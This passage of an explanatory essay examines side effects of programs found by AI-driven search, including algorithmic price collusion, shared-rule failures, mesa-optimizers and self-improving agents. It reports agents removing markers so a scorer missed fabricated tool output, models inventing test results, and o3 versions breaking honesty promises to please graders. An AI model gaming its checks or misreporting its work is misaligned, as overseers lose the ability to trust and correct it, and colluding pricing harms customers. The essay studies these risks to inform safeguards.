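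Search-selected programs have shown a mild form of the problem in benchmarks. For example, a sorting program in Gallego's experiments lost its advantage on unevenly spread data, but it didn't become disastrously slow, and nobody was relying on it. No comparable or worse loss is on record for an evolved artifact in production.

### Competitors that adjust their prices

Competitors respond to each other, so a pricing rule that scores well on past data may earn less in use. Suppose two shops sell the same kettle, which costs each of them $6. Both charge $10, and 100 customers a day split evenly between them, so each shop earns $200 a day. A search for a better pricing rule, scored on a record of the other shop's prices, would find that charging $9.90 attracts all 100 customers and earns $390. But the rival, which keeps charging $10 in the record, would probably match the cut, leaving both shops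 with $195 and a reason to cut again.

This fixed test overstates the benefit of undercutting. A test with simulated rivals that respond could instead lead to higher prices for customers, because the search could find that shops earn more when they don't undercut each other. The score would rise with the shops' earnings and would not count the harm to customers.

Learning algorithms have learned such restraint in simulations. Calvano and colleagues (2020) studied *Q-learning*, in which a program estimates the long-run profit from each price and updates its estimates with experience. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) recounts that these programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level when they competed repeatedly. Economists call this *algorithmic collusion* when no one designed the programs to collude. Fish and colleagues (2026) found that pricing agents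 based on language models could do the same.

The result depends heavily on the set-up. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) had pairs of programs sell identical goods, with all customers going to the cheaper seller. They first tested every pairing of seven conventional learning methods. After ten million rounds, 25 of the 28 markets had prices close to the competitive level, which here is close to cost. They also note that later research found that Q-learning's high prices depend on how much the programs explore, how alike they are and how the market works.

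Bichler and colleagues found that language models set prices differently depending on how the models were deployed. Agents that saw the full history of both sellers' prices and chose a new price every round could keep prices high against copies of themselves. Agents that saw summaries and only occasionally chose a set of possible prices, with a probability for each, moved toward competitive prices. In some mixed markets, one agent set a high price and the other repeatedly undercut it, yet both prices stayed above cost. The researchers conclude that an auditor who examines only the model and its prompt could miss what determines the outcome.

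Differences between sellers can also break up collusion. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), an agent that gives less weight to future profits has more to gain from undercutting its rivals now, which makes high prices harder to sustain.

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) also cites field evidence from German filling stations, where margins in local two-firm markets rose after both firms had adopted pricing software but not after only one had. It cites Musolff (2022), who found repricing patterns on Amazon consistent with tacit collusion, and Brown and MacKay (2023), who found that prices rise for all sellers when some adopt faster pricing technology than others. This last result can occur without two algorithms learning to cooperate, because a slower seller may expect a fast rival to match any price cut and see no point in making one.

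These findings concern commercial pricing software and learning agents. None of the studies identifies a pricing rule that came from an external search like AlphaEvolve, and none of the deployments at Google, Meta or Google Cloud's featured customers sets prices against competitors. The mechanism is real, but the claim that it applies to evolved artifacts is so far a prediction.

### One rule everywhere

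A company that finds a better rule usually wants to use it at every site, which changes how failures add up. Suppose a firm has 1,000 sites and each has a fault on 1% of days. If the faults are independent, about 10 sites are down on a typical day, and almost never more than 30. If all the sites run the same rule and the fault depends on something they share, such as the date, then all 1,000 are down on 1% of days and none on the rest. The average is still 10 a day, but a reserve big enough for 30 sites would cover only 30 of the 1,000 when they all fail together.

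The Exchange outage is a recent example of the second case. Microsoft divides its network into partitions to contain failures, but the partitions shared a weakness, and traffic from failed servers moved to the servers still working. Infoblox counted 32 locations that went offline. Half of them had lost most of their normal traffic within 14 minutes, and email traffic had collapsed around the world within about 20 minutes.

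Google runs the Borg rule across its entire fleet, so a flaw in the rule would be present at every site, though it might cause trouble only at those with an unusual mix of jobs or machines. Sharing one rule also helps engineers, who have only one formula to study and can fix every site with a single correction. Shared conventional software has failed in many places at once, but no published case involves a rule selected by search.

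### When the savings go into more work

A *rebound effect* occurs when people use an efficiency gain to do more, so they save less than expected. Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that with the Borg rule, "more tasks can be completed on the same computational footprint." This means existing machines can do more work, but it doesn't show that Google bought fewer machines or used less electricity than it would have without the rule.

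The size of the effect depends on how demand responds to cheaper computing. If each 1% fall in cost raised demand by 1%, the 0.7% gain would bring in about 0.7% more work, and the number of machines would stay the same. If each 1% fall in cost raised demand by 2%, Google would have roughly 0.7% more machines than without the rule. If demand didn't change, Google could do the same work with about 0.7% fewer machines.

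Google hasn't published the figures that would distinguish these cases, and no measurements of rebound are available for the other deployments either. The difference may matter more at Meta, where one ads model could handle over 60% more requests. If the number of requests stayed the same, Meta could switch off more than a third of that model's servers, keep them in reserve, or use them to run larger models. The same evolved kernels would affect electricity use and the risk of overload differently depending on which option Meta chose.

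A company that fills recovered capacity with permanent work also comes to depend on the rule that recovered it. If engineers had to withdraw the Borg rule, some of that capacity would become stranded again, and the jobs using it would have to run elsewhere.

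## Can the search produce something that pursues outcomes itself?

The side effects described so far can occur even if the artifact doesn't pursue any outcome. A cache rule can leave a database exposed to overload, and a pricing rule can raise prices, though neither rule predicts its effects. An artifact that did pursue an outcome would be harder to contain, because it could look for another way when people blocked the first one. A search might produce such an artifact if the winning program does its own planning, or if the language model that writes the candidates has its own aims and those aims end up in the code.

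### From a formula to an agent

The algorithms and designs a search finds differ in what information they can take in during use, whether any part of them represents an outcome, and whether they can change their behavior to reach that outcome.

| Artifact | What it can read after deployment | Does it represent outcomes? | Can it change its behavior to reach them? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
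| Fixed formula | Current inputs | No | No | Google's Borg ranking rule |
| Rule with memory | Current inputs and its own notes on earlier ones | No, only past events | No; its output varies with history, but it doesn't check whether the output worked | Rules written by Claude for what a cache should discard |
| Adaptive controller | Measurements of what its actions led to | A target, at least implicitly | Yes, but only by making the corrections its design allows | Thermostat |
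| Learned policy | Whatever its sensors or inputs supply | Sometimes | Within what it learned in training | Neural network that plays a puzzle game |
| Agent with tools | Files, test results and other tool output | Yes, in the language model's reasoning | Yes, including by steps nobody foresaw | Coding agent that edits its own program |

Nearly all the evolved artifacts known to be in production belong in or near the first row. Coolblue's demand forecast doesn't fit neatly in any row, because it represents an outcome, future sales, but takes no action to bring it about. Spanner's compaction rules manage a running database and might count as an adaptive controller, but Google hasn't published them.

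An artifact's place on this scale depends mostly on what the user allows the search to write. A search for a formula that reads four numbers will return a formula, however long it runs, but one that can write any program and give it memory and access to tools could return anything in the table.

### Selection and control

In *Selection vs Control* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski argues that people use the word "optimization" for two different things. *Selection* constructs an option, gets feedback on how good it is, and can discard it and try another, so only the final choice matters. *Control* means acting once in a world that nobody can reset. Demski's main example is a heat-seeking missile, which steers by its sensors and flies a single path. Every turn affects both the result and which turns are still possible.

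The parcel firm's search is selection, because the firm can replay last year's orders as often as it likes. The winning rule then has to work under the conditions of control, because the firm can't undo a trip once a van has crossed the town.

Selection often produces controllers. For example, engineers train neural networks to control robots by testing them repeatedly in a physics simulator. A controller can also contain selection. A chess program compares a huge number of moves internally, then plays one that it can't retract. Demski thinks using an inner search like this is the best way known to build a powerful controller, though the search is limited by its model of the world.

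Demski doesn't think an artifact needs an inner search to be agent-like. He lists bottle caps, thermostats, plants, guided missiles and chess programs, and suspects that agency begins before the chess program. A plant has no explicit target, yet it achieves complicated things in a complicated environment. Demski expects that a controller without an inner search could be severely misaligned, although it wouldn't plan a betrayal. Engineers who check the program a search selects only for a planning routine could therefore miss one that pursues outcomes without such a routine.

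The distinction also explains why deployed artifacts are hard to evaluate. One can measure selection by comparing the chosen option with a random one from the same set. A controller takes only one path, so measuring it requires an estimate of what would have happened otherwise. Google needed such an estimate to work out how much capacity its old scheduling rule would have stranded.

Demski admits that the boundary is blurred. One of his hard cases is the *multi-armed bandit*, in which someone repeatedly chooses among options of unknown value and receives the good or bad result each time. A company that scores candidate programs on live customers faces the same problem. It still compares and discards programs, but every program it tries, including the bad ones, affects those customers.

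### When the winner does its own searching

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) examines when a training process will produce a system that itself optimizes. It calls a system an *optimizer* only if the system searches internally for options that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. By this definition, a bottle cap is not an optimizer, even though it holds water in very well, but the person who designed it was.

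The training process is the *base optimizer*. If it finds a system that is also an optimizer, that system is a *mesa-optimizer*. The mesa-optimizer's objective can differ from the score the base optimizer used, because training only requires good results in the situations it covers.

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with an agent rewarded for reaching a door in a maze, where every door in training is red. An agent that looks for doors and an agent that looks for red things earn the same reward. If the doors are later blue and the maze contains other red objects, the second agent will navigate skillfully to the wrong place. A held-out test on new mazes would not reveal the problem if their doors were also red. This is worse than ordinary overfitting because the agent is still competent at reaching the wrong target.

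Evolved programs can meet this definition of an optimizer without being dangerous. Pelleriti and colleagues included mathematical tasks, such as packing circles into a square, because these tasks reward new search algorithms. A winning program that tries many arrangements and keeps the best is itself an optimizer, produced by the evolutionary search. But its objective is written in readable code, and it chooses only where to place circles. An inner search is more worrying when it chooses among actions in the world and nobody can read its objective.

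Hubinger and colleagues use a simple model to show when inner search pays off. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the number of remaining options. The base optimizer has P bits to spend, and the artifact will face N kinds of situation that each need a different policy. If the artifact can do x bits of optimization itself in each situation, and finding such an artifact costs the base optimizer f(x) bits, then each situation receives

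(P − f(x))/N + x

bits in total. The base optimizer must spread its remaining effort over all N situations, while the artifact can use its full x bits in whichever one it meets.

Suppose P is 1,000 and f(x) is x², a function chosen only for illustration. With 2 situations, the best value of x is 1, and the artifact's own search supplies 0.2% of the total. With 10 situations, the best x is 5 and the share is about 5%. With 60, the best x is 30 and the share is about 95%. The best design therefore shifts from a formula worked out in advance to an artifact that searches for itself as the task becomes more varied.

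Hubinger and colleagues expect a penalty on running time to discourage inner search, which suggests that searches for fast kernels are unlikely to produce it. A preference for short programs should encourage it, because a general search routine can be shorter than a list of answers. They also point out that gradual training may never reach a mesa-optimizer if a partly built optimizer performs no better than none. This is probably less of an obstacle when a language model writes the candidates, since it can add a complete search routine in one edit.

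### Planning inside trained networks

In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues offered theory instead of examples, and they thought the systems of the time did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers. Since then, researchers have found planning inside small neural networks that nobody designed to plan.

The most detailed case is in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), which examines a network that learned by trial and error to play Sokoban. In this puzzle, the player pushes boxes onto targets, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The network stores its planned moves in groups of internal values called *path channels*. It extends possible paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and removes paths that run into obstacles. The strongest remaining path then suppresses the others.

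To test this account, the researchers erased the information stored in the network's 59 path channels, which lowered the share of levels it solved by 57.6%. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered the share by 41.3%, while erasing 37 other channels lowered it by 10.5%. When the researchers strengthened the connections that extend paths, the network solved a level of 40 by 40 squares, although it had trained only on levels of 10 by 10. Four other networks that they had trained separately contained similar mechanisms.

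Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that agentic mesa-optimizers exist. The network's objective also differs slightly from its training reward. In training, the network lost 0.1 points for every step, but the values it assigns to its plans don't depend on their length. It still tends to choose short paths, because these are the first to connect a box with a target.

That difference is harmless, and the network can only push boxes. The result shows that training can produce a planner even when nobody set out to create one, but it doesn't show that a dangerous objective is likely. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also reports signs of internal search in a Sokoban agent, and *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) extends earlier evidence that a chess network considers future moves. Taufeeque and colleagues consider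 it an open question whether modern AI agents internally optimize a goal.

Some evidence on language models points the other way. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong thing or by behaving inconsistently. They gave models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

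A model that always picks the same wrong answer has high bias and no variance, while one whose wrong answers change from one attempt to the next has high variance. The researchers define *error-incoherence* as variance divided by total error.

Error-incoherence rose as models reasoned longer or took more actions on science questions, programming tasks and safety questions. In one model family, larger models were more coherent on easy questions but less coherent on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues infer that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

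Hägele and colleagues tested models from 2025, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, and stronger ones may behave differently. A search could also make agents more coherent. In their experiments, combining several attempts reduced error-incoherence, so a search that rewards reliable scores may favor agents that combine attempts.

### Searches that design agents

Some searches already produce agents. In *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, Hu, Lu and Clune (2024) had a language model, the *meta agent*, write programs that direct other language models. For each new design, the meta agent describes an idea, writes the code and checks twice that the idea is new. The system then tests the design and stores the code and its score in an archive for later rounds.

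The search produced new designs but did not change the meta agent. On small visual puzzles, the best design after 25 rounds generated several answers and refined them using feedback from simulated experts. Designs found on one set of mathematics problems also beat hand-made designs on others, by 25.9 percentage points in one case.

In the *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the agents being improved also design the improvements. The system starts with a single coding agent that can run commands and edit files. In each round, it picks an agent from its archive, favoring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent reads the records of its own test runs, proposes an improvement and edits its own code. The system then tests the new version and adds it to the archive if that version can still edit code.

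After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a set of real programming tasks, up from 20% for the first one. It had better editing tools, and it made several attempts at a task and had a language model choose among them. This is similar to combining attempts, which makes errors more coherent. The improvement also held when the agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model the search had not used. With that model, the first agent solved 19% of the tasks and the best one solved 59.5%.

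These agents belong in the last row of the table because the starting agent already contained a language model that could predict results and revise its plans. The search left that model unchanged and improved only the tools and working methods around it, so these agents are not an example of selection creating a goal from nothing.

In a separate experiment, the Darwin Gödel Machine gamed its own measure. The language model sometimes wrote that it had run a test when it hadn't, and made up the output. Zhang and colleagues wanted agents that did this less often, so their scoring program checked the model's own text for markers that the agent's code added whenever it really used a tool. Finding them there meant the model was imitating a tool call.

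One agent scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. It had removed the markers from its records, against instructions, so the scoring program detected no invented tool results even though the model still produced them. Another agent scored 1.67 without removing the markers, and it did reduce the number of invented results. The scoring code was hidden from the agents while they edited themselves, and Zhang and colleagues say that agents gamed the score more often when they could see the code.

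The model may not have been trying to cheat. A comment in the changed code describes the edit as a switch to a more structured record format, which is a routine change for programmers. Selection would have favored the edit whether it was deliberate or accidental. In both cases, the agent had disabled the check on its own behavior, which a formula for ranking machines cannot do.

### Newer self-modifying agents

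*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lets agents rewrite both the code that does the task and the procedure by which they improve themselves. Evolved agents added long-term memory and a record of which changes had helped. The researchers then took agents evolved on paper reviewing and robot training and had them produce graders for mathematics solutions, a new task. Within 50 rounds, the graders reached a median score of 0.63. Graders produced by agents from a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine adapted to the same two original tasks scored zero. Nearly all of the benefit came from the improvement procedure.

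In the robot task, the agents wrote reward functions that were used to train a simulated four-legged robot to walk. So the search selected a program that wrote an objective for another optimizer. A mistake in that objective could affect the behavior of a robot that the agent's author never tested directly, although here the score did measure how the trained robot moved.

The agents in the main experiments could not change how the system scored them or chose parents. Zhang and colleagues kept both fixed for stability and safety, but also report early results from letting the agents improve how parents are chosen. They warn that keeping test tasks hidden doesn't stop agents from gaming the scores used during the search.

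Other successors change what the search rewards or when it ends. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by how well its descendants perform. An agent with a mediocre score of its own can then win because it produces better agents. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while it works. Testing such an agent before release covers only the version that existed then.

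Agents that keep changing can also become less safe without pursuing a harmful goal. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes how an agent can remember actions that earned good feedback and later copy them in situations they don't suit. An agent can also save a flawed program and later reuse it in a more sensitive task. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) found that evolving an agent's workflow could raise its rate of unsafe behavior, even when the added step only combined several answers. Like the traffic at the school, safety doesn't influence the search unless it is part of the score.

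### Aims that come from the proposer

Unlike the hand-written rules of genetic programming, a language model contains much knowledge about the world outside the evaluator. Pelleriti and colleagues note that a search can gain by recombining ideas already in the model. In Gallego's experiments, Claude Opus's output called one setting the benchmark case.

This knowledge can help people whose interests the score doesn't measure. A model asked for a delivery rule might write one that avoids school streets because it has learned that parents dislike vans there. But the model's habits and preferences also influence which of several equally high-scoring programs it writes.

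Suppose a model had an aim of its own and sometimes wrote code that served it. If that code didn't affect the score, it would be as common among winners as among candidates. If it lowered the score, selection would work against it, but only if the model also wrote candidates without it. If it raised the score, for example by exploiting errors in the evaluator, selection would favor it.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence about such aims. A *reward-seeking* model acts on its beliefs about what the program grading it will reward. This is hard to detect because the model behaves well whenever the grader rewards good behavior. The researchers trained two copies of a model on invented documents that made opposite claims about what the grader rewards, then compared the copies' behavior.

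They applied this method to unfinished versions of OpenAI's o3 model that had not had safety training. One test made the model choose between keeping a promise to be honest and completing its task. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded completion, and 9% when they said it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. So reward-seeking increased during training, at least on this test and some others.

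A proposer like this would write code to satisfy the evaluator, even where that conflicted with what the user wanted. This would probably lead to more reward hacking rather than a hidden plan for the world. However, the measure doesn't distinguish a model that pursues a high score for its own sake from one that does so to protect another aim. The released o3 model may also behave differently from these versions. No published experiment appears to have tested whether a proposer pursues its own aims inside a search like AlphaEvolve's.

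How far a model could advance such an aim depends on the artifact. In a formula that ranks machines using four numbers, it could at most favor some machines over others, and an engineer can check every term. It could do far more through a long program with access to files and the internet. The model has no record of earlier rounds except the programs and notes in its prompt, so to pursue an aim over many rounds, it would need to have the same tendency each time or leave something useful in the code.

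In the Darwin Gödel Machine's main programming experiment, the same model rewrote the agents and ran inside them. If that model had an aim of its own, every agent in the archive would share it. Selecting better tools and workflows might change how often the aim affected the agents' behavior, but it could not remove the aim from the model.

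## What follows when the results speed up AI development?

AlphaEvolve found a tiling rule for Google's chips that cut Gemini's training time by 1%, although the search had scored only a kernel's running time. Gemini models write AlphaEvolve's candidate programs, so faster training could let the next model start proposing kernels slightly sooner. No evaluator in this loop measures that effect, so the search can't favor a kernel because of it.

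Google could use the saved time to finish training early or to train a slightly better model. Either way, the computing power is unlikely to sit idle. When OpenAI restricted work on its most capable models in August, the chips assigned to those models in one kind of training fell by 59.2% in a week, and work on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026).

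The search also saved labor, which the 1% doesn't include. Novikov and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it cut kernel tuning from months of work to days. Engineers could restore the old kernel at any time, but any model already trained with the faster one would keep the benefit.

### How much one kernel can save

Let p be the share of training time that the kernel took before the change. A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast needs 81.3% of its former time, so it saves 18.7% of p. Since the whole training run became 1% shorter,

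p × (1 − 1/1.23) = 0.01

and p is about 5%. (If "23% faster" means that the running time fell by 23%, p is 4.3%.) Doubling the kernel's original speed would save 2.7% of training time, and making it ten times as fast would save 4.8%. Even an infinitely fast kernel would save only about 5%, including the 1% that Google already has.

These savings are small compared with the usual pace of progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the computing needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that pace, a 1% saving equals about three days of progress, and the full 5% about 18 days.

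### When gains fade and when they compound

A 1% gain can lead to further gains if the models it helps to train find new improvements. Suppose each gain leads to another one g times as large. As long as the gains are small enough to add up, the total is

1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1 / (1 − g)

times the first gain if g is below 1. If g is 1 or more, the total has no limit.

| g | Total from a first gain of 1%, after 10 rounds | Eventual total |
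|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | 2.0% | 2% |
| 0.9 | 6.5% | 10% |
| 1 | 10% | No limit |
| 1.1 | 15.9% | No limit |

In practice, g changes as the easy improvements run out. However large g is, the savings from Google's kernel can't exceed 5%, so continued gains require new targets, such as other kernels, chips or training methods. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" for this reason. AI might rapidly improve one part of the training process until no further gains are possible there, or until the parts it can't improve account for most of the cost.

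A chain with g above 1 would be an unbounded consequence, at least in size. The interface limits what the kernel computes, but not what people do with the time it saves. People would still have to train and deploy each new model, so the chain would depend on their decisions as well as on the search.

In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) studies the same threshold in a model with delays. His "reproduction number" is the extra research productivity that a gain in ability brings, divided by how much harder that gain makes further progress. Only the productivity that survives testing, training and release counts. When the number is above 1, gains grow from one development cycle to the next. Their growth rate is limited because each gain has to wait for a new model. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, a gain could grow at most 2.25-fold in a year,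 no matter how many chips the company bought.

Rapid progress doesn't show that a company is above the threshold, since more staff and more chips can also produce it. Several companies can cross the threshold together even if none of them does so alone. If two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7, and improvements at either one add 0.4 at the other through publications, shared tools and staff who change jobs, their combined number is 1.1.

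### From kernels to chips

In 2025, Novikov and colleagues called the gains from this feedback "moderate" and wrote that each round took months. They saw training future models on AlphaEvolve's discoveries as a natural next step. That could have a larger effect than a faster kernel, because it would improve the model's proposals as well as make the model cheaper to train.

A year later, Novikov and colleagues reported that AlphaEvolve had become a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs, Google's AI chips. A better chip could speed up nearly all of training, so the 5% limit doesn't apply. But designing a chip often takes years, so this feedback loop is much slower than the one through kernels.

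The 2026 review doesn't give a new figure for Gemini's training time, the speed gained from the new chips or how long a feedback cycle takes, or say whether Google has trained Gemini on AlphaEvolve's results. Public evidence shows that AlphaEvolve now works on more parts of the feedback loop, but the only measured effect on Gemini's training is still the 1% reduction in training time from 2025.

### AI research done by AI in 2026

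There is far more data on coding agents, which researchers use for all kinds of work. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organization was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, agents had run for fewer hours than people worked. These hours are a weak measure of how much the agents achieved. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and very little of the agents' output was high-level planning.

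Anthropic has compared its models with its researchers at making research decisions. Cunningham and colleagues, citing Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, report that Claude Mythos Preview beat the researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025. Anthropic also reported that its engineers were merging about eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

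METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, cautions that code output is difficult to map to research productivity and that self-reported gains, which range from about twofold to fourfold, need careful interpretation (METR, 2026). In one of METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions, eight times as much code implies that coding agents make individual researchers more than twice as productive.

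METR staff also spent eleven weeks at Anthropic to measure the overall effect. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes their findings. On well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration was 1.4-fold.

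Outsiders can't fully check this estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic, to avoid helping competitors, redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk.

### A sudden improvement in prediction

OpenAI's models offer another sign of acceleration. In *pretraining*, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict text, and its *loss* measures how badly it predicts. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed the losses OpenAI had published for 13 models, measured on company code it had kept out of training. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

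The data doesn't show how much of this came from AI. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a user of the online forum LessWrong offers a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and when it solved the problem, two years of human research and a backlog of unused computing power took effect at once. The user treats this as the default explanation, not an established fact. It fits the timing of the change, so the sevenfold figure is weak evidence that AI research has begun to speed itself up.

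Loss also leaves out the later stage of training, in which models learn by trial and error to solve problems and write code. Kaplan (2026) points out this gap in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which also publishes Anthropic's own loss curve. Lorica (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. The two models had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of general ability.

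An earlier acceleration, when companies introduced "reasoning" models, also had other likely causes. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, found the acceleration in three of four measures of ability. At the time, companies were using more trial-and-error training and giving models more computing power to work through each answer.

### What the searches contributed

None of these figures separates artifacts selected by external search from the work of agents in general. The two also overlap. An agent that writes ten versions of a kernel, times them and keeps the fastest is running a small external search, but OpenAI would count it as agent work in its statistics.

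A kernel's later effects don't depend on how somebody found it. If a Google engineer had written an equally fast kernel by hand, Gemini's training time would also have fallen by 1%, and later models would have benefited just as much. The evolutionary search produced the first 1% saving, perhaps sooner than it would otherwise have come. The size of any further gain depends on how useful the resulting models are to researchers, whether or not those researchers use AlphaEvolve.

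Searches like AlphaEvolve may still matter more than the published 1% suggests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who thinks much of the acceleration comes from using computing power more efficiently. Faster kernels improve efficiency, but so do better training methods and better data, and no company has published how much each contributes.

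### Could the acceleration sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate of whether AI progress could now keep accelerating without more researchers or more chips. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. In the terms used above, their calculation is

g = return to research × extra research effort per index point × index points per unit of efficiency

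The *return to research* is the growth rate of training efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. In their data, both tripled each year, so the return is 1. The last factor is about 6.5 when efficiency is measured on a logarithmic scale, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. For g to reach 1, each additional point must therefore raise research productivity by about 15%.

They estimate that each point raises productivity by only about 9%. Claude models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. At 9% per point, that compounds to a factor of four, which matches the productivity gain Anthropic's staff reported from a recent model. To reach the threshold over that period, the staff's productivity would have had to rise roughly tenfold.

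With the 9% figure, g is about 0.6. A 1% saving in training would add 0.065 points to the next model's score, which would make research about 0.6% more productive and eventually raise efficiency by another 0.6%. Further rounds would bring the total gain to about 2.4%. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make g smaller. But 9% is an average over the whole period, and they expect recent points to be worth more than earlier ones, which would raise g.

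The result is also sensitive to the estimated return to research. Cunningham and colleagues mention another estimate from Epoch AI, in which efficiency across all stages of training improves tenfold a year instead of threefold. With the same growth in inputs, this would raise the return to 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7% per point, below the estimated 9%. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that coding agents' share of its research computing had grown 100-fold in six months. If research inputs are growing faster than assumed in the calculation, the return is lower and the threshold is higher.

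Self-sustaining acceleration is easiest to argue for if AI does all the research. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in a 2025 report for the research group Forethought that progress in software alone might then keep accelerating. Making AI 1% more efficient would let the same chips run roughly 1% more AI researchers. If the return to research was above 1, progress would speed up even without new chips. Of the two estimates above, 1 is exactly at this threshold and 2.1 is far above it.

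The main objection is that researchers need experiments as well as ideas. If testing each idea takes a week on a thousand chips, ten times as many AI researchers with the same chips can test no more ideas than before, although they may choose better ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only about 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and that experiments used most of the rest. A faster kernel eases the shortage of computing a little, because experiments that use the same operation also run faster.

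How much the shortage matters depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this with data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. Cunningham and colleagues describe the results as inconclusive. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, argue that settling the question will take experiments.

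Better methods may also need larger training runs to be useful. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which ability equals computing power multiplied by either the quality of the methods or computing power itself, whichever is smaller. With 100 units of computing power, raising the quality of the methods from 10 to 100 increases ability tenfold, but raising it further has no effect. Past improvements in methods have helped large training runs more than small ones. That may be because companies looked for methods that suited their growing supply of chips, and they might have found different ones if the supply had stayed fixed.

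Agents may also run out of easy improvements. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent that optimizes an algorithm to an apple-picking robot that can reach only the low branches. The agent's first results can be impressive without showing that it can find the harder improvements. Searches with an external evaluator face a similar limit, because they work best where testing an idea takes little computation, as with timing a kernel. Finding out whether a new model design is better may take a large training run.

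Two of the economics paper's authors write in a METR note (2026) that the evidence for any one of these bottlenecks isn't overwhelming and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Forecasters have disagreed widely. In August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that growth in effective computing (the amount of computing multiplied by its efficiency) would triple by 2029, while forecasters with strong track records gave 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028.

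Cunningham and colleagues think progress is more likely to accelerate first on tasks that are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics, than across AI's abilities in general. Much safety work is harder to check. A program can time a kernel in seconds, but no comparable test can establish that a new model will behave well when it isn't being monitored. OpenAI acknowledges that safety research may not keep pace with its models' abilities and that more capable systems can become harder to monitor. Faster development would also leave less time to find and fix problems before the next model arrives.

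## Which safeguards limit the effects after deployment?

The most dependable safeguards restrict what an artifact can do or make it easy to withdraw. Tests, proofs and monitoring also catch many faults, but only in the quantities someone chose to check, so an effect nobody thought of can go undetected. The first safeguard applies before the search produces any code.

### Narrow interfaces

After their trials with unrestricted cache rules went wrong, Dwivedula and colleagues built Vulcan, a system in which the language model writes only the part of a program that makes a decision. Engineers write the rest, including the code that collects measurements and the code that carries the decision out. The model's part must take one of two forms:

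- A VALUE function reads the state of the system and returns one number, such as how many servers to run.
- A RANK function gives every candidate a score, and the engineers' code then picks from the ranked list. In a cache, for example, it discards the item with the lowest score.

Google's rule for placing jobs works like a RANK function, with Borg removing unsuitable machines beforehand.

Neither function can store anything between decisions. If the model's code needs a moving average of recent requests, it has to call a library that engineers have already checked. The model writes the function in Anvil, a small programming language without pointers, recursion, unlimited loops or any way to reserve memory. Every program that follows Anvil's rules therefore can't touch memory it shouldn't, doesn't use more and more memory over time, and eventually stops. Nobody has to test for these properties,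 but they depend on the library, because a memory bug in a library function would void the guarantee for every program that calls it.

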